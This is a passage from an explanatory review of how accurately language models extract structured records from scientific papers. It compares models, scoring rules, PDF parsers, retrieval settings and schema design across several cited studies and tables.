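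For the test, they drew 50 papers at random from those that LitCurate had already found and screened by abstract. A mineral physicist listed 220 records in these papers, and a second expert audited the list. Four models then extracted the data with the same schema and prompt, and the physicist paired their records with the reference data by hand. Shakya and colleagues report how many reference records each model found and how many extra records it produced, both as a percentage of the 220. They do not report precision for whole records, but it follows from these two rates:

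record precision = found / (found + extra)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is 95.5 / (95.5 + 23.6), or 80%. The precision column in the table contains these derived figures.

| Model | Reference records found | Extra records | Record precision (derived) | Field recall in matched records | Fee per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 99.4% | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 23.6% | 80% | 98.2% | $0.21 |
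| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | 7.3% | 93% | 94.0% | $0.10 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.6% | 1.4% | 98% | 97.3% | None (run locally) |

Record precision here is the share of extracted records that have a counterpart in the reference data. Such records can still contain a wrong field. Extra records, which have no counterpart, are not necessarily wrong. Most of those in the calcium study were real but unrequested data, and Shakya and colleagues do not say how many of theirs were real.

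Precision can be misleading by itself. Qwen3.6 27B, the only open-weight model of the four, has the highest precision in the table because it found 118 records and produced only 3 extra ones, but it missed nearly half of the 220 records. Its high field recall applies only to the records it found.

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recovered roughly 94% of the reference data, Fable 5 89%, Gemini 86% and Qwen 52%. These estimates come from multiplying the share of records each model found by its field recall, and they assume that the missed records had as many filled fields as those found. GPT-5.6 Sol also returned 52 extra records that someone would have to sort through. Shakya and colleagues chose Fable 5 for their database.

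As in the calcium study, the numbers were easy to extract, and Fable 5 extracted all three numerical fields with near-perfect recall. Every model did worst on the type of equation, because papers often use an equation without naming it next to the values. Most of Fable 5's field errors were entries in fields that the physicist had left empty, and very few were wrong or missing values.

All of these scores come from tests in which the right papers had already been found. Romanov and colleagues also asked seven research agents, which can search the web, to find the literature and extract the data. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found on average 53.7% of the 19 papers used in the review. Even combined, its five runs recovered only 39.9% of the expected values.

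LitCurate did better, but its finished database had at least one record from only 37 (74%) of 50 open-access papers that Shakya and colleagues knew contained relevant data. Nine of the 13 missing papers were not among the search results the software kept. If Fable 5 found about 89% of the records in each paper it received, the database probably contains around two thirds of the published records it should.

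### Long series of similar experiments

High scores are harder to reach when a paper reports many experiments that differ in only one or two values. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) extracted experiments on breaking down PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. A typical paper on this topic keeps the same catalyst and solvent and changes the amounts, temperature or time. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 of 78% against reference data covering 295 experiments from 24 papers.

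That figure comes from a lenient test. A program compared ten fields in each pair of records, gave each field a penalty between 0 and 1, and accepted the pair if the catalyst names were similar and the average penalty was below 0.30. A record with two entirely wrong fields could therefore count as correct. The test also left out experiments whose results appear only in graphs.

The team then extracted 3,942 records from 561 papers and had a second model compare each with its source. The second model accepted 67.5% of them unchanged. It proposed 508 corrections to catalyst mass and 327 to solvent mass, far more than to most other fields. Bin Javaid and colleagues suggest that chemists often state the masses once, in the methods section, and then give only ratios in the results table. The extracting model has to carry the masses over and calculate the rest, which is much harder than copying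 a number.

The true share of sound records is probably above 67.5%, because many of the second model's proposed corrections were unnecessary. When people reviewed 120 of them, 49% fixed a real error and 48% replaced one acceptable value with another. However, the check covered only records that GPT-5.6 Luna had produced, so it could not detect experiments that Luna had missed.

*TASCopilot* (2026) describes an assistant for neutron scattering, a physics technique that uses beams of neutrons to study solids. After the team revised its extraction prompt, one member reviewed 59 new records and found that 56 (95%) were correct and had a sound citation. This score also measures precision but not recall, and it is probably too high because the records came from the same 33 papers that the team had used to improve the prompt.

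### Why scores range from 15% to 95%

The scoring rule alone can change a score by tens of points. In the food study, the expert accepted about half of the fields from a model whose F1 was 10.6%. Shakya and colleagues also let an expert decide whether two records matched, allowing for different units and reported uncertainties. Exact matching would presumably have lowered their scores, though by less, because half of their fields are numbers. The 14.4% for GPT-4o therefore does not mean that 86% of its answers were wrong.

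Accuracy also depends on the model. When Ning and colleagues replaced Llama 2 13B with Llama 3.1 70B in ChatExtract, precision rose from 7% to 48%, though recall stayed between 11% and 13%. The second model was both newer and larger, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Romanov and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than its predecessor, V3.2, on the calcium papers, but V4's best and worst runs differed by as much.

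A recent model can still score badly. In Romanov and colleagues' calcium study, DeepSeek V4's recall, the share of expected values it got right, averaged about 86% over five runs. When He and colleagues tested it in November 2026, its recall was 24% for nanozymes and 48% for perovskite solar cells, which are named after the crystal structure of their light-absorbing layer. One difference is that Romanov and colleagues gave the model a whole paper and an expert's prompt, while He and colleagues used retrieval, so the model saw only excerpts, a list of fields and general rules.

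The excerpts may well be the main reason for the low recall on nanozymes. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, the best of the fifteen models, had a recall of 24.5%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B came within three points of it. This small gap suggests a problem common to all the models, perhaps that the excerpts often lacked the data. He and colleagues caution that the cause cannot be determined from their totals.

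The variety of the papers may have affected scores more than the inclusion of papers without relevant data. Ning and colleagues' random selection included 163 papers with no bandgap, but ChatExtract with Qwen2.5 extracted data from only about five of them, so most of its 56 false records probably came from papers that did contain bandgaps. The calcium and mineral papers each covered one narrow subject, so an expert could anticipate the difficulties and write a suitable prompt.

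A prompt can supply both the format of the answer and knowledge of the subject. The food-extrusion example mostly supplied the format. In the study of PET, where the prompt already contained detailed rules, adding one example raised F1 by only 2.5 points, which could be chance. The expert prompt for the calcium papers also supplied knowledge of the subject. When the models wrote their own prompts instead, all seven became less accurate, including GPT-5.5, which lost about 5 points.

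In almost every study, some data fields are much easier to extract than others. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, found that the strongest open-weight models scored 0.97 on a paper's year of publication but did much worse on researcher-defined categories and open-ended evidence. A schema of dates, countries and printed numbers will therefore produce a higher average score than one that includes experimental variables or the state of a protein. Numbers are easy to extract only if the model can copy them, as the masses in the PET records show.

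None of these studies isolates the effect of scientific field on accuracy. He and colleagues come closest because they tested the same fifteen models on nanozymes and solar cells. Average F1 was lower for nanozymes (21.6% against 26.9%), as was recall (14.0% against 23.0%), but precision was higher (54.0% against 34.4%). The two schemas also covered different kinds of data, and He and colleagues rightly decline to say which field is harder.

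### When precision is still only moderate

Ning and colleagues describe the precision of several tools in their study, mostly between 40% and 50%, as "moderate". That still describes many small or older open-weight models, particularly when they receive only single sentences or excerpts. In one test by Tan and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3.5-9B had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 39.6%. Stronger models can also have moderate precision. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen-Max reached 74.8% precision on nanozymes but only 59.1% on solar cells, even though the prompt named the material each time.

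The description no longer fits recent commercial models that receive the full text of a relevant paper and a prompt written for the subject. In the mineral study, between 80% and 93% of the records these models extracted had a counterpart in the reference data. Sundaram and colleagues write that some of the best pipelines typically achieve precision and recall from the high 80s to the mid-90s, in percent. This range matches the results of Fable 5 and Gemini on minerals, but it is too optimistic in general, because GPT-5.6 Luna fell about ten points short of it on the PET experiments, even with lenient matching.

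Accuracy tests also lag behind the models that people use. *RSI-Atlas* (2026) describes records that GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 extracted from 6,976 machine-learning papers. The records contain 147,787 entries on how researchers evaluated their methods, each with a page number and a supporting quotation. The team marked 6,220 of the records as partial, mostly because nobody had yet reviewed whether they were complete.

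## Why complete records fail more often than single fields

A database user needs every field of a record to be right at once, because the correct bandgap is useless if it is attached to the wrong material. Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a record has six fields and a model gets each of them right 95% of the time. If an error in one field makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the share of fully correct records is

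0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.735

A record is fully correct only if every field in it is correct. Suppose each record has six fields, and a model extracts each field with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, more than a quarter of the records would contain an error. To get 95% of the records fully right, the model would need a field accuracy of 99.1%.

Errors often occur together, for instance when a model reads the wrong row of a table, so more records are fully correct than if errors were independent. At a field accuracy of 95%, the share of fully correct records could be anywhere between 70% and 95%, so the 73.5% for independent errors is close to the worst case.

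In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) measured how often models extracted single fields and whole business documents correctly. They work for Cleanlab, which develops software for catching extraction errors. The table shows their results for GPT-5. The last column gives the share of documents that would be fully correct if errors in different fields were independent.

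| Documents | Fields | Fields right | Documents fully right | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial texts | 7 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 69% |
| Data tables | 7 | 95.6% | 76.0% | 73% |
| Texts with personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 46.0% | 30% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 30.0% | 35% |

The simple multiplication works well for the two schemas with seven fields, but with 56 fields it predicts far too few correct documents. Most of those fields are probably empty in any one text, so the errors would cluster in the texts that contain the most personal data. The insurance result is slightly below the prediction. This may be chance, but it can also happen when one field is much harder than the others, because using the average accuracy then overestimates how often the whole record is correct.

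The same calculation applies to the mineral study, in which Shakya and colleagues used six fields per record. Claude Fable 5 got 95.7% of the fields right in the records it found. The researchers do not report how many of those records were right in every field, but the share must be at least 74%, and it would be 77% if errors were independent. Since the model missed about 11% of the records, it probably extracted around two thirds of the 220 reference records without error. Many of the flawed records would still be usable, because the most common error was an entry in a field that the physicist had left blank.

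### From single fields to linked fields

Tan and colleagues designed their test to show how scores change as a model has to link more fields. The test uses 52 papers on five topics: hotel energy use, body measurements and eyesight, plant stress, carbon storage and biodiversity, and compassion and burnout. They tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5).

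The questions were about either study descriptors (the population, country and sample size) or variables and effects (what the researchers measured, how they tested for a relationship and how strong it was). For both subjects, the models first extracted single fields, then records of two or more linked fields. Finally, they had to give exact answers based on all the papers on a topic, such as the mean sample size or the number of different variables. The first two rows of the table give the mean F1 under the medium matching rule, and the last gives the share of answers that were exactly right.

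| Task | Study descriptors | Variables and effects |
|---|---|---|
| Single fields | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Linked fields | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Exact answers over all papers on a topic | 39.0% | 2.3% |

F1 dropped by more than 20 points on both subjects when the models had to link fields. Tan and colleagues conclude that assembling records is a major source of error. Their scores for individual questions support this conclusion for variables and effects, but not for study descriptors.

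Every linked question about study descriptors includes the population, which was hard to extract even on its own. Averaged over the models, F1 was 83% for the country and 75% for the sample size, but only 41% for the population. Records combining the population with the country scored 51%, those with the population and sample size 36%, and those with all three fields 42%. On average, adding other fields to the population did not lower the score. The models' main difficulty was presumably matching the annotator's level of detail when describing the population, which would also explain why lenient matching raised these scores so much.

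### One association record, step by step

Linking is harder for variables and effects. For example, a hypothetical paper might report a correlation of 0.31 between height and eyeball length in girls. A complete record needs the predictor (height), the outcome (eyeball length), the statistical method, the condition under which the result holds (girls only) and the effect size (0.31), which measures the strength of the relationship. The table gives the five models' mean F1 at each step, with one paper per prompt.

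| What the model must extract | In the example | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | height; eye length | 72.4% |
| Predictors | height | 59.9% |
| Outcomes | eye length | 70.5% |
| Predictor and outcome as a pair | height and eye length | 44.5% |
| The pair and the method | + Pearson correlation | 44.7% |
| The pair, method, condition and effect size | + girls only, 0.31 | 35.0% |

Performance drops most when the models have to pair predictors with outcomes. A paper that compares four body measurements with three features of the eye has 12 possible pairs. If it reports each pair separately for boys and girls and by two statistical methods, it has 48 effect sizes, any of which would look plausible in any of the 48 records. The nine papers on eyesight come close to this, with 328 effect sizes in total, or about 36 each.

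Adding the statistical method did not lower F1 on average, probably because a typical paper uses only one or two. Adding the condition and the effect size lowered F1 by another ten points on average, but the models differed widely. Qwen 3.5-122B lost 18 points at this step, GPT-5.4 lost 3 and MiniMax-M2.5 lost none. Gemma 4 had the best score for the complete record, at 46.1%.

An earlier study on the same five topics, *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026), examined what 4,430 wrong records from GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL had in common. In 15.5% of them, the model had found a real pair of variables but swapped the predictor and the outcome. A correlation would still be right after the swap, because it is the same in both directions, but a regression coefficient generally would not be.

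The other common mistake, which is more serious, is attaching a real pair to the wrong method, condition or effect size. This happened in 21.6% of the 2,403 wrong records that included at least a method. Tan and D'Souza found it mostly in papers that use the same variables in several analyses. Every item in such a record is in the paper, so searching the text for each item would not reveal the error. Together, the two mistakes explain only a minority of the wrong records.

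### All papers at once or one at a time

Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of supplying the papers. One put all 9 to 11 papers on a topic into a single prompt of 107,000 to 176,000 tokens. The other gave each paper its own prompt, then used a final prompt to merge the results.

Mean F1 for linked fields about variables and effects rose from 38.1% with all the papers in one prompt to 48.3% with one paper at a time. All five models improved, four of them by between 5 and 9 points and the smallest, Qwen 3.5-9B, by 22. Some of Qwen's gain may have little to do with linking. With all the papers in one prompt, it scored exactly zero at matching variables to their units, which looks more like a failure to answer than a long series of wrong matches.

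When the models received one paper at a time, F1 for single study descriptors fell from 69.6% to 63.0%, although about 70% of that drop came from MiniMax-M2.5, whose results also varied a lot between runs. F1 for single fields about variables and effects rose slightly, from 63.5% to 65.8%, and F1 for linked study descriptors hardly changed.

This pattern makes sense if the main risk of a long prompt is that the model confuses similar items. Ten papers on eyesight contain hundreds of effect sizes that a model could mix up, but each paper usually has only one country to extract. Most extraction projects already process papers separately, so the scores for one paper at a time are more relevant.

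### Exact totals

Errors also compound across papers, because an exact total or mean needs every record behind it to be right. If a model gets the sample size right in 90% of papers, it will get all ten right in a set of ten only 35% of the time. The models' lists of study descriptors had an F1 of 80.3%, but only 39.0% of the answers based on them were correct.

Totals for variables are harder still, since each topic has between 40 and 126 different variables. A model that counted 125 instead of 126 would get no credit. The 2.3% means that the models almost never gave an exact answer, but it does not measure how far off they were. The models also had to count and average without running any code. Anyone building a database would normally use software for this, but the totals would still be wrong if records were missing or duplicated.

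Tan and colleagues gave the models no tools or subject-specific instructions, so they regard the scores as a lower bound for complete extraction systems. They tested only one closed model, GPT-5.4, which is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol used in the mineral study. They ran it only once because of the cost, so it is unclear how much its scores vary. The single annotator's habits may also have affected the scores for some fields, such as the population, more than for others.

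### Scattered evidence and unstated conventions

Linking is harder when a paper gives the parts of a record in different places. Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, extracted data on drug candidates that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. Each record has to identify the compound, the target protein, the cell's own protein that the compound recruits, the type of experiment and the cell line. It also has to give the measurements, mainly the maximum degradation and the concentration that produces half of it. Chemists often report these details in separate sections, tables and supplementary files.

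On 15 papers that the team had not used to develop its prompt, the workflow's F1 was 97% for the half-maximum concentration and 96% for the maximum degradation. It extracted the experimental conditions much less reliably. For the maximum degradation, it found only 65% of the treatment times in the reference data. It found all of the concentrations used, but only 62% of those it extracted were correct.

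Rao and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to a difference in conventions. Their annotators recorded a treatment time only if the paper explicitly linked it to the measurement, whereas the model sometimes inferred one from the context. The inferred times looked reasonable when people checked them but still counted as errors. This does not fully explain the low score, because extra times would lower precision, which was 91% for treatment times. The score was low mostly because the workflow missed times that the annotators had recorded.

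The model and the annotators can also disagree about what counts as one record. *HUGO-CS* (2026) describes a dataset on cold spray, a process that builds metal coatings by firing powder at a surface at high speed. The model got 94.55% of the fields right on average in the experiments it extracted. But from one paper it reported twelve "experiments" because it put tensile strength and hardness in separate records instead of grouping them by processing conditions. The measurements were correct, but a materials scientist could not use these records to see how strength and hardness vary together.

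Clearer rules can solve much of this problem. Rao and colleagues started with a prompt that listed the fields but gave no rules for extracting them. A program then compared the model's errors with seven annotated papers and added rules to the prompt, such as reading each value together with the compound and cell line in the same table row. F1 for whole records rose from 62.6% to 98.0%, while F1 for the fields inside matched records rose only from 96.2% to 97.6%. With the original prompt, the model had missed experiments much more often than it had misread their values.

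The 98.0% is probably too high, because the team measured it on the same seven papers it used to choose the final prompt. On the 15 other papers, F1 was 93%, even though a record counted as correct only if all five identifying fields matched. The team corrected about 5% of its reference records after seeing the model's output, which may have raised the scores a little. Even so, this is strong evidence that language models can link fields well when the subject is narrow and the rules are explicit.

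### Too many similar candidates

Papers with long series of similar results cause many of the remaining failures. In the final dataset that Rao and colleagues released for the 15 papers, 24 of the 29 missing records came from a single paper, and 21 of those belonged to five compounds that the model missed in a dense supplementary table. Errors clustered like this damage a database less than the same number spread over all the papers, and a person could correct most of them by checking one table.

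Tan and D'Souza similarly report that their models found an average of 45% of the complete records in papers with one to five association records, compared with 32% in papers with more than 30. These percentages are doubtful and at best show a trend, because the same study gives an F1 of zero for complete records, which is impossible if the models found a third of them.

The length of a document seems to matter less than the amount of data to be extracted from it. Ferguson and colleagues found that credit agreements had the highest success rate in their benchmark, although they run to between 100 and 250 pages and the model had to find only a few details in them. Research papers were much shorter and had a schema of only 16 fields, but some had more than 100 references to list, which took about 25,000 tokens of output. Newer models may handle long lists better.

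### Ambiguous categories

Some fields are unreliable even when there is nothing to link, because reasonable people could fill them in differently. *SciLitBench* tested 22 open-weight models on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. The best models scored 0.97 on the year of publication, which has a single value, but three other fields could each have several labels. The benchmark scores these by Jaccard overlap, the number of labels that the model and the reference share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. If each has two labels and they share one, the overlap is 0.33.

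The best overlap was 0.70 for the subject area, 0.61 for the stage of the review that the paper automated and only 0.37 for the computational approach. Part of the gap between the accuracy of 0.97 and the overlap of 0.37 comes from using different measures. No second person independently annotated these fields, so it is also unclear how well two experts would agree on the approach. If experts often disagreed, a better model could not raise the score much.

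*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) found a similar weak point when it compared the answers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotations of 536 papers. Accuracy was above 65% for most fields but below 60% for "Main disciplines", where the two models agreed only 67.1% of the time. They did better on free-text fields, where GPT-4.1 scored 81.6% and GPT-5 scored 85.0%. A field with a fixed list of options can therefore still be hard if several options could apply.

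A complete record is right only if every field is right, so one ambiguous field can make most of the records in a dataset wrong. In the calcium study, the troponin preparation was right 80.7% of the time, so complete records could not be right more often than that. In a separate test for *SciLitBench*, the older open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B screened 1,000 papers and then extracted data from the 33 that remained. It got every evaluated field right in 4 of them, or 12%, though with so few papers the true rate could be from about 3% to 28%. On the full set of 888 papers, the same model had an accuracy of 0.97 for the year but an overlap of 0.23 for the computational approach, so that field alone could account for most of the failures.

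## Preparing the papers, the schema and the prompt

Before extraction, someone has to choose a parser, decide how much text to supply, define the schema and write the prompt. These choices can matter more than the choice between two good models. On the glass-composition papers that Jahin and colleagues used, ArticleMiner with Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 81.0% when given PDFs and 94.7% when given ready-made tables. Replacing Opus 4.6 with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 lowered F1 on the same PDFs by less than two points.

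### Getting tables out of PDFs

The ready-made tables came from three public datasets, as text with the rows and columns already in place. Jahin and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on both kinds of input, sending the same models a few-shot prompt with three worked examples and using none of ArticleMiner's other components. The table gives F1 scores for Opus 4.6.

| Papers | ArticleMiner, PDFs | ArticleMiner, ready-made tables | Few-shot prompt, PDFs | Few-shot prompt, ready-made tables |
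|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass compositions (111) | 81.0% | 94.7% | 59.5% | 88.3% |
| Machine learning (15) | 55.9% | 82.1% | 41.6% | 75.8% |
| Drug discovery (9) | 31.8% | 60.7% | 15.9% | 50.9% |

The simple prompt with ready-made tables beat ArticleMiner with PDFs for all five commercial models in the study and across all three subjects. A team should therefore look for machine-readable tables, such as those in a publisher's XML files, before it builds an elaborate system for reading PDFs.

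Parsing failures seem to have lost whole tables more often than they corrupted numbers. With Sonnet 4.6, recall on the glass papers was 66.4% from PDFs and 91.1% from ready-made tables, while precision was higher from PDFs (98.2% against 91.5%). Part of the gap may not come from parsing, because a model that starts from a PDF also has to work out which tables are relevant. The ready-made sets presumably contain only the tables that annotators had selected (14 for the nine drug-discovery papers).

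If only PDFs are available, the choice of parser matters a good deal. Jahin and colleagues ran ArticleMiner with each of five parsers alone, with all five together and with one left out. The table gives some of the F1 scores, all from runs using Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model than Sonnet.

| Parsers | Glass | Machine learning | Drug discovery | Geochemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docling only | 71.7% | 56.3% | 26.2% | 47.9% |
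| Camelot only | 43.7% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 48.0% |
| All except Docling | 43.5% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 46.0% |
| All except Camelot | 72.5% | 55.3% | 24.8% | 47.9% |
| All five | 71.0% | 47.6% | 20.8% | 54.3% |

Combining all five parsers beat the best single parser only on the geochemistry papers, and even that gain is uncertain. The comparison covers 26 papers, but its 54.3% score is identical to the one Jahin and colleagues report elsewhere for 28 papers, so the score may come from a different run.

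A poor parser can also spoil the output of better ones. The other three parsers, Marker, MinerU and pdfplumber, each scored about 66% on the glass papers when used alone. Combined with Camelot, they scored 43.5%, almost the same as Camelot alone. This may be because the model received several conflicting versions of the same table. Docling alone seems a sensible starting point, and comparing its output with ten or so of the original PDFs would show whether it fails on a particular journal's layout.

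### Supplementary files and figures

Many geochemists publish their measurements in spreadsheets that accompany the paper, and ArticleMiner reads these files with ordinary code. It keeps the names of files, sheets and columns, because they often contain information that is missing from the rows. A workbook called "ICP-MS_results.xlsx" gives the measuring technique, a sheet called "sphalerite" gives the mineral, and a column headed "Au_ppm" gives the element and the unit.

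If the code recovers too few rows, a language model reads a preview of the file and suggests how to read the rest. It can indicate which row holds the headers, whether the table is sideways or which column contains the sample names. For example, if the headers are in row 3, the code can skip the two lines of licence text above them instead of treating them as column names. The model supplies only these hints, not measurements, so it cannot invent a number at this stage.

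With Sonnet 4.6, ArticleMiner's F1 for finding the samples was 60.8%, while the few-shot prompt, which received only the text of the PDF, scored 0.8%. The gap shows how much a team can lose by downloading only the PDFs, because much of the data was in files that the model never received. It is a poor measure of the prompt's quality, both for that reason and because some of the samples the model did find had names that did not match the reference data.

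The choice of model hardly mattered for these papers. The five commercial models all scored between 75.5 and 76.3 in total, presumably because the same code read the spreadsheets for each of them.

Some tables exist only as images, which ArticleMiner can pass to a model that accepts images. Without this step, Sonnet 4.6's F1 on the machine-learning papers fell from 52.2% to 4.8%, while Haiku 4.5's fell only from 51.6% to 48.4%. Such a large difference between two models from the same company suggests that something else in the set-up also affected the result.

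These tests do not measure how reliably models read values off graphs. Ning and colleagues left figures out because they judged the available tools too unreliable. They suggest using an image-reading model to find the figures that contain relevant data, so that a person has to read values from only those.

### Whole papers or retrieved passages

A program can send the language model the whole paper or only the chunks that retrieval selects. To rank the chunks, an *embedding model* turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program compares these with the numbers for a query such as "bandgap value". If the chunk containing the data ranks too low, the language model never receives it.

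Ning and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. They took a paper whose 179th sentence contains the words "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)" and extracted ten sentences around it. They then repeatedly added five sentences before and five after until they had the whole article. This produced 37 texts of increasing length, all containing the same value, which they ran through six versions of LangChain.

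As the text grew, the value sometimes dropped out of the results and later came back. Adding sentences moved the boundaries between chunks, which changed the text that shared a chunk with the value, and some of the new, irrelevant chunks ranked above the one that contained it. Ning and colleagues also report that an identical chunk could get a different similarity score depending on the text around it. This is surprising because embedding models normally process each chunk separately. Even without this effect, the moving boundaries and competing chunks would be enough to explain the losses.

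Adjusting the retrieval settings helped only to a point. Chunks of 1,000 tokens generally worked better than chunks of 500. Passing more chunks to the model improved F1 when the chunks were small but sometimes lowered it when they were large. Ning and colleagues settled on ten chunks of up to 1,000 tokens each. Together these are close to the length of a short paper, so retrieval removed little text but could still leave out the value to be extracted.

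In *Beyond Isolated Dots*, Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that retrieval also often made results worse on much longer inputs. They tested models on building tables from sets of academic, financial, legal and medical documents, with 64,000 to 1.8 million tokens per task. Even when given everything at once, the best model had an F1 of only 42.7% for table cells.

With current models, it is probably safest to provide the whole text of one paper at a time, which also avoids mixing up results from different papers. The evidence is indirect, since none of these studies tested a current model on both whole papers and retrieved passages from the same scientific articles. Retrieval may still be necessary for a thesis or a long report, and some services have page limits. Ferguson and colleagues explain that the two Claude models in ExtractBench failed on all ten credit agreements because Anthropic's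 service accepted PDFs of at most 100 pages.

### Preprints and published versions

Ning and colleagues ran all their tools on two versions of the same 200 papers, the preprint and the publisher's PDF. They expected nearly identical scores. For ChatExtract with Qwen2.5, F1 was 18% on the preprints and 27% on the published versions. One LangChain variant did worse on the published versions, scoring 20% compared with 26% on the preprints. ChemDataExtractor scored 15% on both.

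The authors had seldom changed the relevant content between versions. Ning and colleagues compared the parsed texts and found mostly small local differences. Published versions have more complicated layouts and more material outside the main text, and such differences can shift chunk boundaries, as the added sentences did in the ZnO test. However, retrieval cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatExtract does not use it and had one of the largest gaps. ChatExtract works through the text sentence by sentence, so a page header in the middle of a sentence might be enough to spoil an answer.

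The gaps were about as large as the error margins, so they do not show that published PDFs are better. They do mean that a score measured on preprints may not hold for the publisher's files. A team should test its method on the kind of file it will use and note which version each record came from.

### What the schema should specify

A field called "concentration" leaves the unit, the treatment of undetectable amounts and the spelling of the substance up to the model. ArticleMiner specifies such details in a *task module*, a set of lists and rules that an expert writes for each subject. The four modules in the study each contain 60 to 220 entries. They cover the permitted terms, the other spellings that map to them, rules for filling one field from another, validity checks, the fields that identify a record and the format of the final database.

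The prompt lists the labels the model may use, called the *controlled vocabulary*. After extraction, software converts any remaining variants to these labels. If a term is not on the list, ArticleMiner keeps the original wording, and the validity checks determine how to handle it. This is better than forcing the term into the nearest category, because an unfamiliar term may be a gap in the vocabulary rather than an error.

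Unit rules have to cover the places where a unit may be hidden. A glass listed as 55% silica, 25% sodium oxide and 20% calcium oxide could be measured by weight or by number of molecules. These would be different glasses, and often only the table's caption shows which is meant. When no unit is visible, the prompt for glass papers has the model check whether the values add up to about 100%. Jahin and colleagues acknowledge that this check cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of percentage add up to 100.

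Dashes in tables need a definition because their meaning varies. In the glass papers a dash means that a component is absent, whereas ArticleMiner's default for geochemistry is to treat it as below the detection limit. A table's own legend may give it another meaning. The record must also keep inequalities. If chemists report that it takes more than 10 micromolar of a compound to halve an enzyme's activity, dropping the "more than" makes the compound look about as potent as one measured at exactly 10.

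The schema should also define when two records count as the same. For geochemistry, ArticleMiner matches records by sample name and measuring method. It therefore merges the two records of a measurement that appears in both the PDF and the spreadsheet, but keeps separate records for measurements of one sample by two techniques. Matching by sample name alone would have merged those records too.

The official identifiers that SPIRES looks up for each name also prevent confusion over words such as "cortex", which means an outer layer of the brain in neuroscience and a plant tissue in botany. Chhetri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar look-up in their system, StructSense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 matched 91.7% of the terms for research subjects correctly, but GPT-4o-mini matched only 37.5%. For "fish", GPT-4o-mini gave the right scientific name but the identifier for the coelacanths.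 The test was probably small, since both percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 24, and all three models are now old. It would be sensible to have software check that each identifier matches its name.

### How much the domain rules help

On PDFs, ArticleMiner beat the few-shot prompt with every commercial model on every subject. Averaged over the five models, its F1 was higher by 17 points on glass, 10 on machine learning and 13 on drug discovery. With ready-made tables, the advantage fell to 0.5 points on glass and 0.0 on machine learning, but was still 12 on drug discovery. Most of the benefit on the first two subjects therefore came from extracting the tables from the PDFs.

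The few-shot prompt may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. Jahin and colleagues report an input limit of 4,096 tokens for it, which is much shorter than most papers. On the drug-discovery PDFs, all five models had a recall of about 10% with this prompt, which would make sense if the software had cut off the same tables for all of them.

A better way to measure the effect of the domain rules is an *ablation*, which removes them and leaves everything else in place. The table gives F1 for Haiku 4.5 on PDFs with one component removed at a time.

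| Version | Glass | Machine learning | Drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.4% | 51.6% | 25.9% |
| Without domain vocabulary and rules | 56.1% | 43.9% | 23.7% |
| Without validity checks | 71.2% | 41.3% | 21.7% |
| Without retries after suspected failures | 67.1% | 49.8% | 23.1% |
| Without a preliminary skim of the paper | 76.5% | 46.3% | 23.4% |

Removing the vocabulary and its rules lowered performance by 16.3 points on glass but only 2.2 on drug discovery. This seems to conflict with the results for ready-made tables, where the complete system had no advantage on glass. A possible explanation is that a list of oxides helps a model recognise a composition table in badly parsed text, but is unnecessary once someone has supplied the table. Jahin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

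A stronger model may need less help from the vocabulary. When the test was repeated with Sonnet 4.6, removing the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.5 points on machine learning and 1.7 points on drug discovery. With Haiku, the drop on machine learning had been 7.7 points. The repeat test did not include the glass papers, where the effect had been largest.

More processing can also make the results worse. In the preliminary skim, a model reads the paper and lists what the later steps should expect to find, such as the methods and the number of samples. Removing the skim raised Haiku's F1 on glass papers by about four points. With Sonnet on drug-discovery papers, removing it raised precision from 30.4% to 64.9% and left recall unchanged at 34.0%. The cause is unknown, and there were only nine drug-discovery papers. A team should still test each extra step on its own papers before keeping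 it.

### Large schemas

Adding every field that might one day be useful lengthens the output, and Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output length is the best predictor of failure. Every model they tested failed on the schema for financial filings. The research papers, with their long reference lists, needed about as much output as the filings, and only 39% of the attempts on them produced a usable file. The schema for sports results had the deepest nesting, with lists inside lists to six levels, but 90% of the attempts on it were usable.

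Even with newer models, splitting a large task is a reasonable precaution. A program could first request a list of the samples in a paper, then the measurements for a few samples at a time. The outputs must share an identifier for each sample, or someone will have to match the measurements to the samples afterwards.

Of the 103 unusable outputs, 31 had a trivial fault, a stray comma that a less strict program could have removed. Another 41 were empty, so no program could have repaired them.

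### Valid output with wrong values

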